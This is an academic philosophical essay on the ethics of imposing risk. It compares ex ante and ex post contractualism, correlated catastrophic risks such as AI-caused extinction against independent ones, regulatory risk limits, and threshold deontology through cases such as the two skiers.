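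In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that uncertainty about whether a victim exists matters in a different way. Suppose you must either fire a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at a person in front of you, or destroy a sealed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The chance of killing somebody is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box because the person facing the gun certainly exists and you owe them a justification. If you fired the gun and the box turned out to be empty, you would have endangered a real person without protecting anyone.

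Zameska takes this to support some preference for identified victims. The person who might be in the box could fairly object that a one in six chance of existing there is no smaller than a one in six chance of being shot. The argument also has little bearing on the vaccines. All million children exist, and the risky vaccine is practically certain to kill some of them, so the victims are statistical only in the sense that nobody can name them yet.

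Compensation offers a more practical repair. Rahul Kumar, who takes the ex ante view, would permit aviation if airlines took due care and anyone injured had a claim to compensation. Endörfer objects that the ex ante view cannot explain why Jeb should be paid for his actual injury. Suppose fair compensation for an arm is $1 million. Before the accident, Jeb could complain only about a one in a million chance of losing his arm, and $1 would answer that complaint. Paying everyone under the flight paths $1 would cost $10 million, the same as paying the ten expected victims in full, but Jeb would receive only $1 for the loss of his arm.

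Kumar could reply that most people would prefer the guarantee to the dollar, as they do when they buy insurance. Endörfer thinks the ex post view explains the payment more directly, because Jeb's complaint is about the arm. Endörfer also thinks compensation makes the view less restrictive, because Jeb's objection to flying is weaker if the airline can compensate him for most of his loss. But compensation does not weaken the objection of people the debris kills.

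### A small chance of death and a large benefit

Suppose a policy gives everyone the same small chance of death and the same large expected benefit. An ex ante contractualist can accept it without asking for anyone's consent, because each person has better prospects with the policy than without it. This justification depends on people's interests rather than on a guess about what they would say, so it does not appeal to hypothetical consent.

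But the chance of death need not be very small. On Rüger's figures, the risky vaccine would remain better than the paralysing one until it killed one child in five:

0.8 × 10 = 8.

That would mean about 200,000 deaths. If a life with a paralysed leg were rated at 9.5, the limit would fall to 5%, or 50,000 deaths. Rüger's figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the limit depends on comparing death with lesser harms on a single scale. Someone who finds 200,000 deaths unacceptable could dispute the scale or conclude that the eventual victims have a complaint that an assessment of their earlier prospects does not account for.

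People's prospects may also differ. Imagine a technology that a government can launch now or make safe over the next decade. Launching it now would bring a cure that gives an 80-year-old four extra years, but would expose everyone to an independent probability *p* of immediate death. The 80-year-old otherwise has eight years left. A child has 75 years left and will get the cure in time either way. Measured in expected years of life, launching now means

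a loss of 75*p* for the child, and

a gain of 12(1 − *p*) − 8 = 4 − 12*p* for the 80-year-old.

If *p* is 1%, the child loses 0.75 years and the 80-year-old gains 3.88. The child has a complaint against launching, and the 80-year-old has a complaint against waiting. By this measure the 80-year-old's is stronger, so an ex ante contractualist would launch. The two complaints are equal when *p* is about 4.6%, and above that the child's is stronger. (Nick Bostrom has made a related argument about AI from the prospects of people now alive.)

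The vaccinated children could be told that vaccination was in their own interest, but the government can tell the child only that someone else would have lost more if the launch had been delayed. A stricter ex ante rule would permit a risky activity only if nobody could expect to be worse off because of it, so the child would have to get something else in return. A contractualist could also reject expected years as the measure, for instance by giving extra weight to the loss of nearly a whole life.

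On the ex post view, the government should wait. A child who dies loses 75 years, while no 80-year-old loses more than four by waiting. This remains true even if *p* is one in a million, as long as enough children are exposed that some will die. That case is very different on the ex ante view, because each child's expected loss is then about 39 minutes.

### What follows for a limit on each person's risk

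For an ex ante contractualist, each person's probability of death is an important part of the justification, but no single limit suits everyone. The 1% risk was bad for the child but well worth taking for the 80-year-old. A limit must therefore reflect what people could gain and lose, and whether there is a safer way to provide the same benefit. It must also apply to the people most exposed, not to the average risk. The risky and selective vaccines both impose an average risk of 1 in 1,000, but the selective vaccine leaves 1,000 identified children certain to die.

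On the ex post view, the limit should become stricter as more people are exposed. Endörfer suggests that a harm is foreseeable once each of *n* people has a probability of roughly 1/*n* of suffering it. For 60 million people, that is 1 in 60 million, sixty times stricter than the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. The polluter who used the river would also exceed such a limit. Endörfer equates a risk of 1/*n* per person with near certainty that somebody will be harmed, but if the risks are independent, the probability is only about 63%, as with Steuwer's guns. For a probability of 99%, each person's risk would have to be about 4.6/*n*.

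James points out that the appropriate principle may also depend on who is deciding. The risk of killing someone on one drive to the shops may be too small for the driver to consider, but a regulator should take it into account when setting the rules because it is repeated over thousands of journeys. An AI company releasing a system worldwide is more like the regulator. It cannot treat the risk to each person as negligible merely because that person would ignore a similar risk when crossing a street. The possibility that an AI catastrophe might kill everyone together is a further reason not to ignore the risk.

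## Risks that fall on everyone together

Suppose that a technology gives each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. If the risks are independent, about 8,000 people will die annually, and the number will fall between 7,700 and 8,300 in roughly 999 years out of 1,000. Now suppose instead that the technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, and otherwise kills nobody. This is a *correlated risk*, one that harms all those exposed together or none of them. Each person's risk is the same as before, and so is the expected number of deaths, 8,000 a year. But instead of killing about that many people every year, the correlated risk will probably kill nobody for hundreds of thousands of years and then kill everyone alive.

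The risk of human extinction from AI is correlated in this way. Most risk limits are based on experience with gas, roads and factories, where the risks are much closer to independent.

### Prospects and totals

Anyone who counts expected deaths among people now alive must treat the two cases alike. An ex ante contractualist must do so too, at least if a person's complaint depends only on her own chance of dying.

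Many people are more cautious than expected value implies, and caution might seem to count against the correlated risk. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) discusses philosopher Lara Buchak's theory that a cautious person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In one simple version, the person squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. A 0.999999 chance of survival then counts as about 0.999998, so the person treats a one-in-a-million risk of death as two in a million.

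There are two ways to apply this to a population. If we adjust each person's prospects first and then add them up, both cases count as

8,000,000,000 × 0.000002 = 16,000 deaths.

If we add up the deaths in each outcome first and then apply the caution to the totals, the correlated risk still counts as 16,000 deaths. The independent risk counts as only about 8,050, because its total hardly varies from year to year. A planner who is cautious on behalf of humanity as a whole would therefore consider the correlated risk about twice as bad. But Mogensen thinks respect for other people's attitudes to risk supports adjusting each person's prospects first, since the point is to avoid gambles those people would not take for themselves, and with that method the two risks count equally again.

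### The complaints of the eventual victims

Ex post contractualists, who consider the objections of the eventual victims, do distinguish the two cases, but they seem to favour the wrong one. When the number of victims is uncertain, Steuwer ranks the people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off and discounts each complaint by the chance that the person in that position is unharmed. With the independent risk, the person in each of about the first 7,700 positions is practically certain to die, so thousands of complaints count at almost full strength. With the correlated risk, the person in any position has only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so nobody has more than a tiny complaint.

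Steuwer shows how strange this is with another version of his comet example. The government can stop the comet's pathogen by releasing a gas that has a one in forty million chance of turning toxic and killing all forty million Californians. The expected number of deaths is one, the same as when a roulette wheel picks a single victim. An ex post contractualist would normally let Bob Johnson lose his leg rather than use the wheel, but would have to release the gas to save his leg.

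One remedy is to let the Californians add their small complaints together. Contractualists resist this because of Scanlon's case in which a worker, Jones, is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and he should be rescued however many viewers that would annoy. A defender of the remedy could reply that small risks of death may together outweigh a lost leg because death is serious, but that the viewers' annoyance may not together outweigh Jones's pain.

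Steuwer replies that a tiny risk of death is not always so important. It would be better to spare a million people from missing part of the match than to spare one person a one in forty million risk of dying. He adds that ex ante contractualists could add up small risks of death too, which would remove much of the reason for preferring the ex post view. In any case, adding the complaints together would make the gas only as objectionable as the wheel, not more so.

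Victor Tadros, whom Steuwer discusses, defends giving extra weight to the first death. He compares an option that is certain to kill one person with another that has a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two. Both have one expected death, but Tadros prefers the second because he thinks there is a special reason to avoid making harm certain. Steuwer objects that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die too. Applied to the whole world, Tadros's reason would favour a small chance of killing everyone over a near certainty of killing a few thousand.

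### Equality and a shared fate

Egalitarians may have a reason of their own to prefer the correlated risk. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She must give both of them the same medicine. The first would leave each child with considerably impaired sight, which counts as 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second would fully cure one child and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with an even chance of either being the lucky one. Each child's prospects with the second medicine are

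½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825,

so it is better for both of them in advance.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve still think Teresa should choose the first medicine. If she knew whether the second would cure Adam or Bill, she would reject it for the sake of the other. Since she would reject it whatever she learned, she should reject it now.

But suppose the second medicine would either cure both children or leave both severely impaired. Each child's prospects would be the same as before, yet Teresa could no longer say in advance what she would choose if she knew everything. As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge, their argument has no force when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Similarly, in the case of the eight billion, someone with full information would always see that about 8,000 people were going to die for the sake of everyone else's benefits if the risk were independent, but would almost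 always see that nobody was going to die if it were correlated.

This does not make extinction attractive to egalitarians. Blinding both children would make them equal, but Teresa also cares about how well they see. A *prioritarian* gives extra weight to benefits for the badly off but does not care about inequality itself. A prioritarian would have no reason to prefer either risk, because each person has the same chance of the same loss under both, so the expected total of the weighted losses is the same.

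### Fair shares of risk and catastrophe aversion

In *Equity and Public Risk*, the operations researcher Ralph Keeney (1980) found a more general conflict between fairness and avoiding disasters. He considered someone who judges policies by how many people may die and, other things being equal, wants individual risks shared evenly. He proved that such a person must be willing to gamble on the number of deaths.

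A society of two people is enough to show why. Suppose one policy will certainly kill Anna and spare Ben, and another gives each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. Both have one expected death, but the second shares the risk more fairly. It has a one in four chance of killing nobody, a one in two chance of killing one person and a one in four chance of killing both. If *u*(*n*) is the value of an outcome with *n* deaths, preferring the second policy means that

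¼*u*(0) + ½*u*(1) + ¼*u*(2) > *u*(1),

which simplifies to

½*u*(0) + ½*u*(2) > *u*(1).

So anyone who prefers the fairer policy must also prefer an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death. *Catastrophe aversion* is the opposite preference, for a certain smaller loss over a gamble that might kill many people at once. Someone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths cannot consistently hold both preferences.

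The proof depends on the risks being independent, as Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out. They extend it to correlated risks and work out when more correlation makes a risk more catastrophic. In the two-person case, there are several ways to give Anna and Ben equal risks:

| Policy | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
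| Anna is certain to die | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A coin toss picks Anna or Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each has an independent 50% risk | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both die or neither does | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The coin toss gives both people a 50% risk with no chance of killing both, so equal risk does not require a possible catastrophe. But someone who considers only the number of deaths cannot explain why the toss is better than choosing Anna. The explanation requires the distinction that Keeney and Winkler (1985) draw, in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, between the fairness of the process and the fairness of the eventual deaths. The toss is fair beforehand but unequal afterwards, while the policy that kills both or neither is equal at both times. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, analysed six such demands of fairness for a society of two and identified which are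 compatible.

Keeney's result leaves open whether people should be averse to catastrophes. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether people regard the certain loss of one unidentified life among *N* people as equivalent to *N* independent risks of 1/*N*. Their results suggested that a majority were averse to catastrophe. But in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed work from psychology and economics and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it. A practical argument against catastrophe aversion is that a government that pays extra to prevent large accidents will have less money to prevent small ones, and may save fewer lives overall.

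That argument assumes that a death in a large accident is no worse than any other. This is plausible for a train crash, since the rest of society survives it, but extinction does harm beyond the deaths themselves.

### Why it matters that nobody survives

If 8,000 people die in scattered accidents, others can raise their children, take over their work and pay compensation to their families, but if everyone dies, no one is left to do these things. The 8,000 deaths would also hardly shrink the population, because about 130 million babies are born each year.

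Survivors can also correct a mistaken estimate of an independent risk. Suppose experts put each person's annual risk of death at one in a million, but it is really one in 10,000. If the risk is independent, the mistake will be obvious within a year, because about 800,000 people will have died instead of 8,000. If it is correlated, the chance of a century without any deaths is 99.99% on the experts' estimate and still 99% on the true figure. A century without deaths would therefore be almost no evidence that the experts were right, and the first clear evidence of their mistake would come too late to help anyone.

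Extinction would also prevent all later people from existing. The correlated and independent risks have the same expected harm only if we leave these people out. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future people, the expected loss from the correlated risk is ten billion lives, far more than from the independent risk. But many philosophers who defend rights or contractualism refuse to add up lives in this way, and some deny that merely possible people have any claim to exist.

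Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because only these give somebody a complaint. On her view, how wrong an extinction would be depends on how it affected the people alive at the time.

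This makes it hard to explain why the correlated risk is worse. The people alive face the same chance of death in both cases, and a sudden extinction would leave nobody to grieve. Someone with 50 close friends and relatives would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of losing one of them to the independent risk. If the correlated risk killed them, it would kill her too, so she would not have to live without them.

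Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in this kind of contractualism prevents it from giving weight to the interests of merely possible people. They make the same reply to Frick and conclude that both philosophers need a further argument to set future lives aside. If possible people do have complaints, the correlated risk is far worse. But those complaints are hard to measure by anyone's prospects because, as Mogensen points out, it makes no sense to ask what someone's risk-weighted expected welfare would be if she exists in only some of the possible outcomes.

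Existing people can complain about the loss of the future without facing this difficulty. A parent wants her children to outlive her, and a scientist may spend her life on a disease she does not expect to see cured. If either woman dies in an accident, her children or colleagues can carry on. If everyone dies, she loses both her life and the future of almost everything she worked for. Some philosophers doubt that events after a person's death can harm her, but she can reasonably care about them now, and most people make sacrifices for a future they will not see. This complaint belongs to a particular living person, so Finneron-Burns's rule that only existing people can complain does not exclude it.

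### Whether rights can register the difference

Pessimists about rights might say that this comparison proves their point. In *Rights and Risk*, McKerlie (1986) traced the trouble to a basic feature of the rights view, which is that it considers each person's claim separately. Here, each person faces the same one-in-a-million risk in both cases. Under his remedy of group rights, humanity as a whole could have a right to survive, but the theory would no longer be individualist.

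A defender can keep the individualism and deny that each person has the same thing at stake in a correlated risk as in an independent one. On McCarthy's measure, if dying counts as a million units, a one-in-a-million risk of dying is a burden of 1. If dying together with everyone she loves, and losing every project she cares about, counts as 1.5 million, a one-in-a-million risk of that is a burden of 1.5. The numbers are invented, but the right still belongs to an individual, and the burdens differ because of her own interests. For the same reason, an ex ante complaint can be stronger against the correlated risk.

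This reply probably doesn't go far enough for anyone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than 8,000 deaths, because no living person cares about humanity's survival thousands of times as much as about her own. Some people may even prefer a death that leaves nobody behind to mourn them, which would make their burden smaller.

The defender could add that the correlated risk is harder to justify even if the right against it is no stronger. Compensation, lessons and later benefits help to justify the dangers of traffic. A developer whose system might kill everyone cannot offer these, so it would need a much stronger justification beforehand. This argument does not require a group right, because compensation and a fair exchange of risks both matter to individual claims.

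Rights may still not explain everything that is wrong with risking human extinction, such as the loss of people who would never exist. A rights theorist can accept this, much as Smith did about the polluted river. There can be reasons besides rights to avoid risking extinction, just as there are for protecting a forest.

### How regulators treat large accidents

For accidents that could kill many people, regulators often consider a *frequency-number curve*, or FN-curve, as well as individual risk. The curve plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people against *N*. A plant might have one accident every 100 years that kills at least one person and one every 100,000 years that kills at least 100. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph and checks whether the plant's curve rises above it.

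Under HSE's criterion for large accidents, the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people must not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after some improvements, ministers judged the risk just tolerable.

One way to extend this rule is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, so that an accident killing 500 people may happen no more than once in 50,000 years. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be

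1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion a year.

The correlated one-in-a-million risk would be 800,000 times this limit, and even Russell's strictest figure, one in a billion, would be 800 times the limit. A line for catastrophe-averse regulators would fall even more steeply. But these comparisons stretch the rule far beyond its purpose. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

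HSE has not been entirely consistent about how much large accidents should matter. Its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judgements about whether a safety measure costs too much should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But HSE's advice to its inspectors on dangerous chemicals describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in risks that are "purely societally based", meaning risks that are a concern only because of the number of people who could die, not because of the risk to any individual.

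HSE says that comparing costs and benefits is not always sufficient, because society regards some risks as unacceptable when their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". It does not say which risks these are, but a developer who cites HSE's one-in-a-million figure should also quote that statement.

### An individual limit applied to humanity

The mistake of applying an individual limit to the whole population is easiest to see over a longer period. HSE's upper limit for members of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If everyone faced that risk together, the chance of extinction within a century would be

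1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%,

and it would reach 50% after about 6,900 years. For a single person, the same yearly risk adds little to the other dangers of being alive. Her background risk of death averages about 1 in 100 a year over her lifetime, and she will die of something within a century or so anyway.

Humanity has no background risk of extinction comparable to each person's background risk of death. People have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and if they had faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction in each of those years, their chance of lasting this long would have been about one in ten trillion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since nobody could have done the calculation if humanity had died out. HSE compares its one-in-a-million limit with each person's background risk, and that comparison therefore cannot simply be transferred to extinction, even if the probability is the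 same.

### How improbable a disaster must be before we ignore it

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He applies this rule to large and small accidents alike. He relies on the philosopher Heather Douglas's point about the consequences of different errors. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In the same way, wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than wrongly investigating one, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to dismiss the risk.

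Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

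By his own rule, it should be much lower. A crash kills perhaps 150 people, so a system that might kill eight billion would need a risk about 50 million times smaller to keep expected deaths the same. The comparison also leaves open what corresponds to a flight, which could be a single release, a year of operation or the whole development of advanced AI.

The rule does not in itself treat a correlated risk as worse than an independent one. Someone who multiplies deaths by probability would accept the rule and still find 8,000 expected deaths in both cases. To justify demanding an even lower probability for extinction, we must also count the further losses that come from leaving no survivors. The rule is also mainly about when to take a danger seriously, and a regulator can investigate a danger thoroughly and still allow it.

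Price considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything if somebody described a bad enough disaster. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary mugger who demands money by threatening an outcome so terrible that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Price answers that people have to rely on experts to decide which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities some experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a good answer while the estimates are 10 or 20%, but it would no longer work if a developer could show that its system had only a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone.

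## Overriding a right to prevent something worse

A larger catastrophe is usually a stronger reason not to risk causing it, but preventing something even worse can be a reason to take that risk. McCarthy thinks even the pleasure of eating toast can outweigh a person's right not to be exposed to a tiny risk. Many defenders of rights find that too permissive and think a serious right can be overridden only to prevent a disaster.

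In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) compares two people who could each save lives by killing someone. Leona, a surgeon, has five patients who will die without new organs, and she could save them all by taking the organs of a healthy patient in for a check-up. Janik can stop nuclear devices from killing everyone from Washington to Boston, but only by removing a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, which would kill the bystander. Many people think that Leona must not kill the patient but that Janik may kill the bystander.

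*Threshold deontology* accepts both judgements. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that a duty, or the right behind it, is overridden once respecting it would allow a great enough harm. That amount of harm is the *override threshold*. For killing an innocent person, the threshold would be more than five deaths and fewer than several million.

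Even Nozick, who treated rights as close to absolute, allowed that people might infringe them to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror", as Smith notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a more definite version of this idea from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. In his version, people must follow their duties until the consequences of doing so become dire enough, and beyond that point the right act depends on the consequences. If the threshold for torture lies between two and a thousand lives, an official may not torture an innocent person to save two people from a hidden bomb, but may do so to save a thousand.

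An absolutist would tell Janik to let the millions die. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and Elizabeth Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider doing wrong to prevent a disaster. Bernard Williams held that such situations lie beyond morality and that people in them just act. Neither Anscombe nor Williams gives Janik a way to decide what he should do, which may be why threshold deontology attracts people who otherwise take rights seriously.

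The override threshold may be the same for every duty or vary with the seriousness of the infringement. A single threshold is hard to believe. If justifying any infringement required saving a thousand lives, the man in McCarthy's example would not be permitted to take his neighbour's drug to save his own life. On a sliding scale, saving one life might justify taking the drug, while killing the neighbour might require saving a thousand. McCarthy also uses a sliding scale, but a threshold deontologist can deny that it extends to benefits as trivial as toast.

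### Why the number looks arbitrary

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander asks why the threshold for overriding a right should be a thousand lives and not 900 or 2,000. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) summarises his worry as the charge that such thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". On this view, deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples, and nothing else in their theory supports them.

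Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, develops the charge with a series of cases. Terrorists will kill their hostages unless someone murders an innocent person. The first case has one hostage, the next has two, and the last has 400 on a hijacked plane. If the murder is wrong in the first case and right in the last, it has to become right somewhere in between. Thomas Nagel once suggested 50 lives as an example. But nothing about the 50th death seems to explain why 50 are enough when 49 are not, and the difference between right and wrong should not be arbitrary.

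Alexander also objects to what happens just below the override threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger. Janik must let them die. But if he drags one more person into danger, he may kill the bystander and save all 1,000, including the person he has just endangered. Putting that person at risk therefore reduces the number of deaths from 999 to one.

A consequentialist also has a line, since killing one person to save two is a gain and killing one to save one is not. But nobody could exploit it in this way. If one person is in danger and Janik drags in another, he can save both by killing the bystander, but one person still dies, just as if he had done nothing. A threshold deontologist can forbid Janik to endanger anyone, but the oddity remains if a stranger wanders into the danger zone by accident. The bystander then loses his protection because of something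 that has nothing to do with him.

It is also unclear how to reason once enough lives are at stake to override a right. Suppose killing one person would save a thousand, and killing another would save three more. If only consequences matter past that threshold, Janik should kill both, even though saving three lives would not justify a killing on its own.

### Replies to the charge of arbitrariness

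The most popular reply is that the line is vague. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not, but no exact number of hairs separates them. Similarly, killing one person to save five may be clearly wrong and killing one to save a million clearly permissible, with no sharp boundary between them. That would remove the sudden change between 999 lives and 1,000.

Ellis accepts that the change might be gradual but denies that this helps. Red shades gradually into orange, but people broadly agree on where this happens, and that agreement settles how to use the words. Agreement cannot settle a moral question, because a whole society can be wrong. A vague region between 50 and 60 lives therefore needs a justification as much as an exact number does. This seems right. If the threshold is vague, deontologists don't have to give a precise figure, but they still need a reason to place it in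 the hundreds rather than the tens.

A sliding scale puts the thresholds in order. If one life is enough to justify taking a drug and a thousand to justify a killing, the number for breaking someone's arm should fall between them. But the order doesn't settle the numbers, since multiplying all the larger ones by ten would leave it unchanged. The sliding scale also invites the charge that threshold deontology is consequentialism in disguise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the sliding version may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that attaches extra weight to what the agent does. If one killing is as bad as a thousand deaths that the agent merely allows, Janik can decide what to do by counting deaths.

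Others appeal to incommensurable values, which have no common unit. The wrongness of murder does not depend on its results, whereas the case for saving the hostages depends entirely on results, so perhaps there is no exact exchange rate between them. Ellis thinks this makes matters worse, because if nobody can weigh the two against each other, there is no reason to put the line anywhere. A defender can answer that people often compare incommensurable things at the extremes. Someone may be unable to rank a great composer against a great sculptor and still know that either is better than a hopeless beginner in the other's art. This would explain why people are confident about five lives and about a million, but unsure about the numbers in between.

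Ellis would model this part of morality on law. A law's purpose narrows the range of sensible limits, and the legislature picks one within that range. This approach suits dangers that governments can plan for, but it is less useful to Janik, who has only a few minutes to decide and no statute to follow.

Johnson tries to show that the override is already part of deontology. On her view, respect for persons forbids using the bystander as a mere means, but it also requires Janik to take account of everyone his inaction would harm, so the millions matter for the same reason the bystander does. This is a better answer to the complaint that the override is ad hoc than to the complaint about where it starts to apply.

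She also denies that the bystander becomes an expendable resource when killing him would save enough people. She compares Janik with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who can save 10,000 lives by giving away a million dollars. In this version, Janik can save 10,001 people by killing the bystander, for the same net gain. We would admire Claudia for acting with excitement and pride, but we would worry about Janik if he did. He should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls *tragic remorse*, which combines guilt about the act with the knowledge that it was necessary. Johnson takes this to show that Janik still infringes the bystander's right, but does not violate it. A consequentialist could explain the remorse as a useful habit in people who might otherwise kill too readily, but would find it harder to explain why Janik owes the bystander anything.

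### The two skiers

Janik knows that the bystander is innocent. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) ask what a deontologist should do without such knowledge. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may not know that anyone is below. If it is permissible to kill a murderous skier but wrong to kill an innocent one, how sure must the person with the gun be that the skier is murderous before shooting him?

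If any chance of innocence rules out the shot, nobody may ever shoot, since there is always some doubt. But the prohibition will almost never apply if it covers only cases where innocence is certain. The natural compromise is a fixed cut-off, for example permitting the shot when the chance of innocence is at most 5%.

Now suppose that there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people and each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits either shot. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

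1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%,

so the rule seems to forbid shooting both. The person with the gun may save either group but not the two together.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is permissible whether or not someone performs the other, then performing both should be permissible. He sets aside cases in which the acts interfere with each other. For example, a bomb disposal expert might be free to cut either the red wire or the blue wire, but not both, because cutting both would set off the bomb. Shooting the two skiers does not involve this kind of interference, since shooting one does not make the other any more likely to be innocent.

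One could apply the 5% limit to the whole series of shots, so that the first shot uses up most of the allowance. Huemer applies the same rule to criminal trials. A juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99% certainty in the next trial, while a new juror beside him would need only 95%. If all juries shared one allowance, a large society would soon have to stop punishing anyone. Even if each convicted person had only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being innocent, a million convictions would include about 50 innocent people.

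Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answer that rights belong to individuals. On their view, as described in Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), an agent must be "morally certain" about each person he kills, but there is no combined person, skier-one-or-skier-two, who could have a further claim. Shooting both skiers is therefore permissible. Their view also fits criminal justice, which almost certainly punishes some innocent people but may still give each defendant enough protection.

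The reply works for the skiers but fails when many people share a risk. Tenenbaum imagines a driver who wants new running shoes. If he drives to the shop, his car will release a virus that moves around the world for an hour until it finds and kills the one person who is not immune at that moment. Each person's chance of being the victim is about one in seven billion, but somebody will almost certainly die, so surely he should stay at home.

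Huemer makes a similar point about war. Suppose nobody may impose more than a 10% chance of wrongful death on any one person. A soldier can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of dying, so the rule forbids the shot and permits the missile.

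### Discounting a right by its probability

Huemer concludes that the trouble comes from giving some reasons absolute priority over others. If a right has only a finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of infringing it can count as a reason of weight *p* × *W*. A threshold deontologist can accept this, because the override threshold already says how many lives it takes to outweigh the right. If that number is 1,000, a 4% chance of killing an innocent person requires

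0.04 × 1,000 = 40 lives.

This avoids the puzzle about the two skiers, because justifying two shots requires saving twice as many lives as justifying one, and two shots do save twice as many. It also counts far more strongly against the missile, which is certain to kill a million innocent people, than against the shot at the leader's brother. But it changes the verdict about a single skier. In the table below, the cut-off rule treats a skier as guilty if his chance of innocence is at most 5%, and otherwise gives him the full protection of an innocent person, which only saving 1,000 lives can override.

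| Chance of innocence | People in danger | Cut-off at 5% | Discounted right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | May shoot | May shoot (5 lives needed) |
| 4% | 10 | May shoot | May not shoot (40 needed) |
| 6% | 10 | May not shoot | May not shoot (60 needed) |
| 6% | 500 | May not shoot | May shoot (60 needed) |

The verdict in the second row looks wrong to many people, since it protects a man who is 96% likely to be murdering ten others. Perhaps 1,000 is too high an override threshold here. A skier who is about to kill people, even innocently, may have a weaker claim than a bystander, and Huemer notes that many absolutists would allow someone to kill him. If his threshold were 100, a 4% chance of innocence would require only four lives. Discounting does better in the last row, since it is hard to believe that 500 people must die because the evidence against the skier is one percentage point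 too weak.

Tenenbaum rejects both approaches. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants to maximise some value, but a deontologist does not treat respect for rights as something to maximise. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, a statement with a one in ten chance of being a lie is not obviously a tenth as disrespectful. He thinks that risk changes what kind of act someone performs, so different rules apply to killing someone, seriously endangering them and exposing them to a trivial risk.

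Tenenbaum gives the example of a man who drives badly and shoots even worse. A passenger might be more likely to die on a drive home with him than if he fired a few shots at them from ten metres away. Even so, the shots endanger the passenger in a way that the drive does not. Smith drew a similar contrast between making toast and playing Russian roulette at long odds. Tenenbaum's distinction is of little help with a new activity that nobody has yet classified as endangering people or as an ordinary risk.

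In the skier case, Tenenbaum's approach suggests that the person with the gun may shoot both skiers if he knows that each is a murderer, but that this permission does not apply if he does not know it. A 4% doubt may well rule out knowledge, so ten people might have to die. The puzzle also returns in a long war, where a soldier knows each time that his target is an aggressor but also knows that he will probably make a mistake eventually.

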